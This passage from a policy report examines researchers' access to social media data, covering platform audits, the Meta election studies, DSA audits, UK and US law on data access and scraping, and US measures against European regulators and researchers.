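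Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Popularity measures such as likes and views did not explain the difference, which came mainly from videos attacking the other party.

The researchers controlled what the accounts watched, so the difference must come from how TikTok responded or from which videos were available. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment but weak evidence of intent, because a system that learns from users could produce the same imbalance if Republican and Democratic viewers behaved differently. The accounts lacked years of viewing history and did not represent real people whose opinions could change, so the audit cannot show how large the imbalance was for real voters or whether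 it affected them.

Donated data have nearly the opposite strengths. The study of 9.2 million video views from 347 TikTok users, mentioned earlier, covered real people with long histories on the app. It found that people spent more time on TikTok each day the longer they had used it. But without a comparison group, the researchers could not tell whether the recommendations had become harder to resist or whether people who lost interest had quit TikTok and so were missing from the sample.

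The data behind each study therefore limit what it can establish:

| Study | Source of data | What the data support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook's records and changes to its feed | What users saw, and that fewer like-minded posts had no large effect on attitudes in three months | Effects of earlier exposure |
| *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* | The same partnership | How ranked and chronological feeds differed in late 2020 | How they differ without emergency measures |
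| Piccardi and colleagues | Browser extension | That a change in ranking can change feelings | Whether X's own ranking does so |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's feed settings, surveys and an extension | That X's ranking changed exposure and some opinions in 2023 | Why it favoured certain posts |
| Bekavac and Mayer | Published code | Which signals X's ranking can use | How much each counts, and what anyone saw |
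| Ibrahim and colleagues | Test accounts | That TikTok recommended different amounts of matching content to the two parties' accounts | What real users saw |
| Study of donated TikTok histories | Users' own files | How viewing changed over time | Whether recommendations caused the change |

### Working with a platform or without it

Collaboration let the Meta team describe the feeds of a whole country's users and change feeds on phones as well as computers, which no outsider could have done in 2020. Meta made the changes itself, so the results didn't depend on participants staying on the right setting. The larger samples also made the estimates more precise. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that, because they worked independently, they had too few participants to study differences between groups of users.

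Under the terms the academics negotiated, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that they had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

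Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the project for more than 500 hours, disagreed. He considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for others. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

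Meta funded the research but did not pay the academics, who never had the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run it, but could not explore the records on their own computers. Meta also refused to let them invent new kinds of ranking. Piccardi and colleagues later tested a new kind of ranking on X without permission and found an effect.

Researchers can also miss data because nobody tells them it is available. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, and that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer information.

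Meta also influenced which results the public heard about first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments before the other papers, and told Wagner they expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. This may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse. But the first headlines mostly cleared Facebook of blame for polarisation, and Wagner thought Meta's public statement went beyond what the papers showed.

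Independent researchers avoid most of these problems, and a platform that doesn't know about a study cannot adjust its ranking to suit it. But these researchers still depend on the platform's design. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment only because X offered two feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues needed a website that a browser extension could modify. X could remove the second feed or stop extensions from modifying its site without breaking off any partnership.

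Both approaches are worth keeping because their errors differ. Collaboration is better for describing a whole population and detecting small effects, while independence is safer when the answer could embarrass the company. Bagchi and colleagues got some of the advantages of both by using data that Meta had already released and not letting Meta review their work. Vetted access could extend that approach to far more detailed data, including the results of a platform's past experiments. It would not fully replace collaboration, because Article 40(4) gives researchers a right to data but does not let them make the platform run a new experiment.

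### What platforms' own reports cover

Very large platforms must assess their systemic risks every year and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance with the DSA. The resulting reports draw on inside access but mostly address different questions from the studies above.

Solarova and colleagues explain that the firms behind the first audits, published in late 2024, followed a general standard rooted in financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents and samples of code, interview staff, watch procedures, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some checks themselves. These methods suit a system of payment approvals, which will probably work the same way tomorrow as it does today, but a recommender system can treat two users differently, or change its behaviour next week, without any irregularity appearing in the documents.

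Article 38 of the DSA requires each very large platform to offer at least one recommender option that is not based on profiling. A compliance auditor can confirm that the option exists and works. Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of using a chronological feed of the same general kind, and found that leaving the ranked feed did not reverse its influence on people's opinions. X could therefore pass the audit even if the safeguard did little for people who had already used the ranked feed. The study's users were American, so the result is a reason to test the option in Europe but does not prove that it fails there.

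Auditors also lack a common standard. Solarova and colleagues note that the DSA does not specify how much evidence is enough, and that terms such as "plain and intelligible language" have no agreed definition. Two firms assessing the same obligation on two platforms can reach different conclusions even when both platforms comply equally well. Auditors are also paid by the companies they assess, which creates a risk of dependence.

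Auditors can still reach conclusions that are unwelcome to the platform. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how the consultancy FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age verification. This was easier to judge because the auditor could see whether Pornhub had introduced the checks. It is much harder to establish from a company's documents whether a ranking pushes teenagers towards harmful videos.

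The 2026 risk assessments concentrate on children's safety and generative AI, though not all of them are public yet. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear whether these were all the synthetic videos on the platform. Even a complete count would not show how widely the For You feed distributed the videos, which matters more than how many there were.

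The European Commission has begun to test companies' assessments through enforcement, including on children's safety and addictive design, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Independent audits could help, but those above are hard to compare with a platform's European risk assessment because the main experiments studied Americans. A study of EU users that saved both feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did, would allow a much more direct comparison. Compliance auditors could run one themselves and ask the platform for its changelog at the same time.

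## Researcher access in the United Kingdom and the United States

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has a working equivalent of Article 40 DSA. Parliament has given British ministers the power to create a right of access for researchers, but they have not used it. Members of Congress have proposed a similar right several times, but Congress has not passed it. American researchers therefore depend on data from volunteers, data that platforms choose to offer, and data that the courts let them collect.

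### Britain's unused power

Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took full effect on 20 August 2025. It amends the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to tackle illegal content and protect children from harmful content. The new section 154A lets a minister make regulations requiring these services to provide information for independent research into online safety.

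Researchers gain no access under the section until those regulations exist. The regulations could create "researcher access notices", which are formal demands to platforms, similar to the DSA's reasoned requests. They could also impose fees on both researchers and platforms, and provide for inspections, fines and criminal offences. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, could run the system, or the minister could set up a new body.

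A British right could reach further than the DSA in two ways. It could cover any service under the Online Safety Act, so a team studying self-harm could request data from a small forum as well as from TikTok. It could also be open to freelancers and journalists, because research counts as independent if it is not done on behalf of a provider. But the regulations could narrow both the services and the researchers covered, and they can only concern online safety. They might therefore exclude a study of whether women see fewer apprenticeship adverts, although a study of self-harm videos in teenagers' feeds would fit easily.

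The regulations cannot require a platform to break data protection law. But anyone deciding whether a disclosure would break that law must take into account the new duty to provide the information, so a platform could not simply refuse on privacy grounds.

Before making regulations, the minister must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, and representatives of platforms and researchers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set. On 30 March 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it had not yet published a consultation and was still designing a framework with Ofcom, researchers and companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). No draft regulations or timetable seem to have appeared since.

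In July 2025, Ofcom published *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, a report required by the Online Safety Act. It gives ministers three detailed options: clearer guidance on the existing law, new duties on platforms with a regulator as a backstop, and an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers. Figueiredo (2025), in *Platforms face UK push for researcher data access*, predicted that industry resistance and tensions with the United States could hold the plans back.

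Ofcom can already get platform data for its own work. On 30 October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's demands for large amounts of data on how they moderate harmful content. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls this the first legal test of the regulator's new power to request data. The ruling doesn't directly help academics, because Ofcom's powers serve oversight and enforcement. A regulator with good data may see less need for outside researchers, but then nobody else could check its conclusions.

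### What the taskforce recommended

The most developed British proposals come from the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, which the publicly funded programme Smart Data Research UK set up in July 2025. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* describes the taskforce as an expert forum without enforcement powers.

In an earlier report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026) complained that the government had published no plan for carrying out Ofcom's recommendations. They cite Born in Bradford, a long-running health study that asks children how much time they spend online each day. The answers don't show what the children saw. The study's researchers would like to help young people donate their data, but say the platforms' arrangements for this are opaque and discretionary.

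The taskforce published its final report on 9 September 2026. According to Gardener (2026), in *Final report*, it found that researchers still face significant barriers and recommended improving three routes at once, because no single one would meet every need:

- **Scraping:** clearer legal and regulatory guidance for research in the public interest.
- **Data donation:** stronger and more standardised ways for users to share their data.
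- **A statutory intermediary:** an independent organisation to accredit researchers, govern the data and arrange secure access.

It also wants platforms to keep offering APIs, especially for research that needs data in real time.

In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, the report's lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), proposes starting with guidance on scraping and later adding a statutory safe harbour, a law that protects researchers from liability if they meet certain conditions. Data donation could develop from one-off downloads into a continuous feed, possibly under the new British rules on data portability. The intermediary would take longest, because someone has to decide how to fund it, govern it and connect it to the platforms.

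Guidance on scraping would be useful and inexpensive. British copyright law already lets anyone with lawful access copy works for computational analysis, if the research is non-commercial, and a contract cannot remove that right. The British exception is more generous to NGOs than the EU exception for research organisations. But researchers still face uncertainty over platforms' terms, computer-misuse law and data protection.

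The intermediary is the only one of the three routes that could supply exposure data on people who had not volunteered. If the intermediary held a dataset itself, a second team could check the first team's results without asking the platform for the data again, which would avoid a weakness of vetted access under the DSA. But the intermediary would depend on platforms to supply complete data, so it would need the power to inspect the original records and catch errors like the one in Facebook's data for Social Science One.

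Boutopoulou also asks who will check new safety measures. In August 2026 Meta agreed in a settlement, subject to court approval, to set default time limits for American teenagers and restrict their late-night use. The British government expects similar protections for British users. Without exposure data, outside researchers in either country would struggle to tell whether these measures change what teenagers see or whether teenagers watch the same videos earlier in the evening.

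### British rules on scientific research and consent

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has since amended it. The changes that affect research came into force on 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific". It makes no difference who pays for the work or whether it has a commercial purpose. Public health studies count only if they are in the public interest.

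This test is much looser than the EDPB's six draft factors and omits independence, publication and contribution to general knowledge. A campaigning NGO would find it easier to show that its work qualifies, and a platform could argue that its A/B tests do too. However, the public-interest condition might exclude a platform's private study of whether its feed made teenagers depressed.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, updated its guidance on research on 18 November 2026. *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026) explains the new definition, broad consent and the safeguards researchers need. Two of the safeguards are stricter than the text of Article 89 GDPR. Research processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and researchers generally may not use the data to make decisions about the people in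 it. The February draft, *What is research related processing?* (2026), also required organisations to demonstrate that the processing was necessary for research, so a company can't qualify just by calling a product test scientific.

Broad consent now has a statutory basis too. In the EU it rests on a recital and on the EDPB's interpretation. In the UK, consent to an area of scientific research is valid if:

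- researchers cannot fully identify the purposes when they ask;
- asking for such consent fits the recognised ethical standards of the field;
- people can agree to only part of the research, as far as its purposes allow.

Researchers must still meet the other requirements for valid consent, such as giving people a free choice.

The table compares the two systems.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | No definition in the GDPR's articles; six factors in the EDPB's draft | Any research that can reasonably be described as scientific |
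| Broad consent | Recital 33, with further safeguards in the EDPB's draft | Valid by statute on set conditions |
| Research use of data first collected for something else | Presumed compatible with safeguards, but needs a legal basis | The same, unless the original legal basis was consent |
| Data first collected on consent | New consent or another suitable legal basis | Normally new consent |
| Telling participants about a new research use | Required if the data came directly from them | Not required if impossible or disproportionate, but researchers must protect participants in other ways, including by publishing the information |
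| Answering a user's request for their data | No general limit on the search in the GDPR's text | Only what a reasonable and proportionate search can find |

UK law is stricter than EU law about reusing data collected on the basis of consent. The research presumption would not apply if the team with 1,500 donated TikTok histories were British and had relied on consent to study an election. The team would normally have to ask the volunteers again before sharing the histories for a study of depression. An EU university might be able to rely on its statutory research task instead. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a university receiving the data for the first time would not be reusing it, although the university that sent it might be.

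The British team could have avoided this restriction by relying on its public research task from the start. Volunteers' protection therefore depends partly on the legal basis named in the privacy notice, which few of them will read closely.

The rules in the last row of the table could affect data donation. British users are entitled only to what a reasonable and proportionate search finds, and a platform that needs more details to find the data can pause the response deadline while it waits for them. This shouldn't affect viewing histories that users can download automatically, but it gives platforms another argument against providing less accessible data, such as inferences.

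### The American bill

No federal law in the United States gives researchers access to platform data, and no general federal privacy law gives users a right to a copy of their own data. California's privacy law gives residents a right to access their data, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right also covers inferences about them. A research team there could therefore collect from residents some of the same kinds of data that Europeans donate.

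The main proposal for a federal right of access is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties first published as a draft in December 2021. Under the bill, researchers at universities and non-profit organisations would submit projects to the National Science Foundation. Large platforms would have to supply data for approved projects under privacy and security rules, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce these requirements. The bill would also require platforms to publish information about advertising, widely shared posts and recommender systems. The first draft would also have protected researchers from being sued for scraping platforms responsibly.

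The versions of the bill introduced in 2022 and 2023 expired without a vote. Boutopoulou reports that senators have reintroduced it, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The design resembles vetted access under the DSA, except that the NSF would approve projects instead of the Digital Services Coordinators. Research would therefore depend heavily on an agency whose priorities can change with the government. In April 2025 the NSF ended grants for research on misinformation and announced that it would not support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. Having several institutions or an independent body approve projects would reduce that risk.

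### Scraping and fake accounts in American courts

American auditors have no right to platform data, so they rely more on scraping and test accounts. This used to carry a risk of prison, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors sometimes argued that this covered people who broke a website's terms.

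In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers challenged that interpretation because they wanted to run an audit much like the apprenticeship one. They planned to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. They argued that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

In March 2020 a federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It reasoned that private companies could otherwise write criminal law through terms that few people read and companies can change at will. The court therefore found that the planned research was not a crime, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. The ruling is useful to other researchers, but it does not bind other judges because it came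 from a trial court.

In 2021 the Supreme Court supported a narrow reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, which binds every American court. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held by six votes to three that people exceed authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Their motive doesn't matter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test and said the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary users, for instance for using a false name on Facebook.

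The court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can restrict access, or whether a contract can too. The question matters to a researcher who registers a test account under an invented name. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting people merely for breaking a website's terms, but it can change that policy.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles, which anyone can open, to tell employers which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop, and hiQ sued. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that hiQ had a serious argument that the Act did not apply, because nobody needs authorisation to open a public page. The ruling concerned a temporary order, but it remains the leading decision on scraping public pages.

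hiQ still lost. Later that year, the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who opened fake accounts. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. The same methods can therefore be lawful under the computer-misuse Act and still break a contract. A court in California narrowed the contract risk in January 2024, when it held that Meta's terms did not stop the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Auditors who need a personalised feed usually have to log in, so this helps them less.

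*X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* limits what a platform can recover under such a contract. The centre (CCDH) had reported, based partly on posts it had scraped, that hate speech was spreading on X. X sued in 2023, claiming tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. It also accused CCDH of using another organisation's login to access data held by an analytics company.

A federal judge in California dismissed X's case against CCDH in March 2024 under a state law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. He reasoned that X's losses came from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH published, not from the scraping. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false, and it could not recover those losses through a contract claim instead. The computer-misuse claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological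 harm that the Act covers. X appealed, and it is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

After these cases, a university team that ran twenty passive test accounts and published its results would face little risk of prosecution. It could still face a contract claim, but would have a good argument against paying damages for advertisers that left because of its findings. However, few states' laws against such lawsuits are as strong as California's. The rulings also do not prevent a platform from closing researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to the team at New York University.

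### Whether the First Amendment allows compelled access

Any American access law would face the objection that the government cannot force companies to speak. On this argument, ranking a feed is an editorial decision, like choosing a newspaper's front page. A newspaper forced to give government-chosen researchers its records of every rejected article might start editing with those researchers in mind. The law professor Eric Goldman has made this argument against mandatory transparency about content moderation.

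US courts have accepted parts of the platforms' free-speech argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. Two months later, in *X v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It held that these reports forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts.

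Supporters of access reply that exposure data, which record what users were shown, are factual. They argue that a record of the platform showing a user an advert in 140th place contains no opinion about hate speech, and that the company could give it to a researcher without having to publish or endorse anything. American law already requires companies to disclose facts about their finances and the safety of their drugs. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and does not unduly burden speech.

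*Moody* also leaves this reply open, because the court said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards. Much personalisation comes close to this, although most feeds combine it with rules about what the platform allows.

A law requiring ranking and exposure records regardless of subject would probably have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than California's, which singled out controversial subjects. Judges could still limit *Zauderer* to advertising, or worry that officials would approve research projects whose politics they liked. A safe harbour for scraping is easier to defend constitutionally because it does not compel disclosure.

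### Visa bans and investigations since 2025

The Trump administration treats much European platform regulation, and some related research, as censorship of Americans. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners the government considers complicit in such censorship. He objected in particular to foreign officials demanding that American platforms adopt moderation rules that go beyond the officials' authority.

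On 23 December 2025 the State Department applied the policy to five Europeans:

- Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had promoted the DSA;
- Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH;
- Clare Melford, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites;
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, the heads of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

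Rubio accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing viewpoints they opposed. The government relied on a provision that lets it exclude people whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy.

Ahmed is British but lives permanently in the United States, so he also risked deportation. He sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for his speech. On 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him, without deciding whether the policy was lawful.

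American organisations have also come under investigation. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had used an account on X to find major brands' adverts beside pro-Nazi posts. The FTC said it was investigating whether such groups had helped organise unlawful advertising boycotts. In August a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the watchdog's reporting. The FTC appealed.

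That same month the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to comply with the DSA or the Online Safety Act might break American consumer law. The administration has since applied to support X's court challenge to its DSA fine.

Giving a researcher a record of what a feed contained does not remove any posts, unlike foreign rules that remove Americans' lawful posts, to which a government may legitimately object. The findings could equally show that a platform suppresses conservatives. The measures are also likely to deter people they do not name. For example, a German doctoral student at an American university may avoid studying election posts if she thinks she could lose her visa for it.

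### Using the DSA from outside the EU

Researchers in Britain and America can use both DSA routes. If a platform refuses them public data because of their location, they can cite the Commission's decision against X, though X's appeal could weaken it. For non-public data, they apply directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, and must meet the same conditions as a team in the EU.

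British teams can receive personal data from the EU under the European Commission's decision that UK law protects data adequately, which it renewed in December 2025. Most American universities cannot use the EU's equivalent arrangement with the United States, because it covers only organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation. They would normally need standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the European Commission, and an assessment of the risks from American law. Remote access also counts as a transfer, for example when a researcher in Boston logs in to a secure environment in Dublin.

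A university outside the EU may also be unable to use the public-interest legal basis that European universities rely on, because the public-interest task must come from EU or member-state law that applies to the institution. It could try to rely on legitimate interest instead, but for political or health data it would probably still need an EU or member-state research law that covered it. The simplest solution is for an EU university to apply for the data and analyse them, while the foreign partners help design the study and see only anonymous results.

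British researchers using the DSA would still have to study risks in the EU. They could, for example, compare what Irish teenagers saw before and after a ranking change, then argue that British teenagers were probably affected in the same way. They would be unlikely to obtain British teenagers' records through the DSA unless they could show that they needed them to study risks in the EU.

NetLab UFRJ and the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy found that data access was uneven and often limited in the EU, the UK and Brazil, so better laws don't guarantee that researchers get better data.
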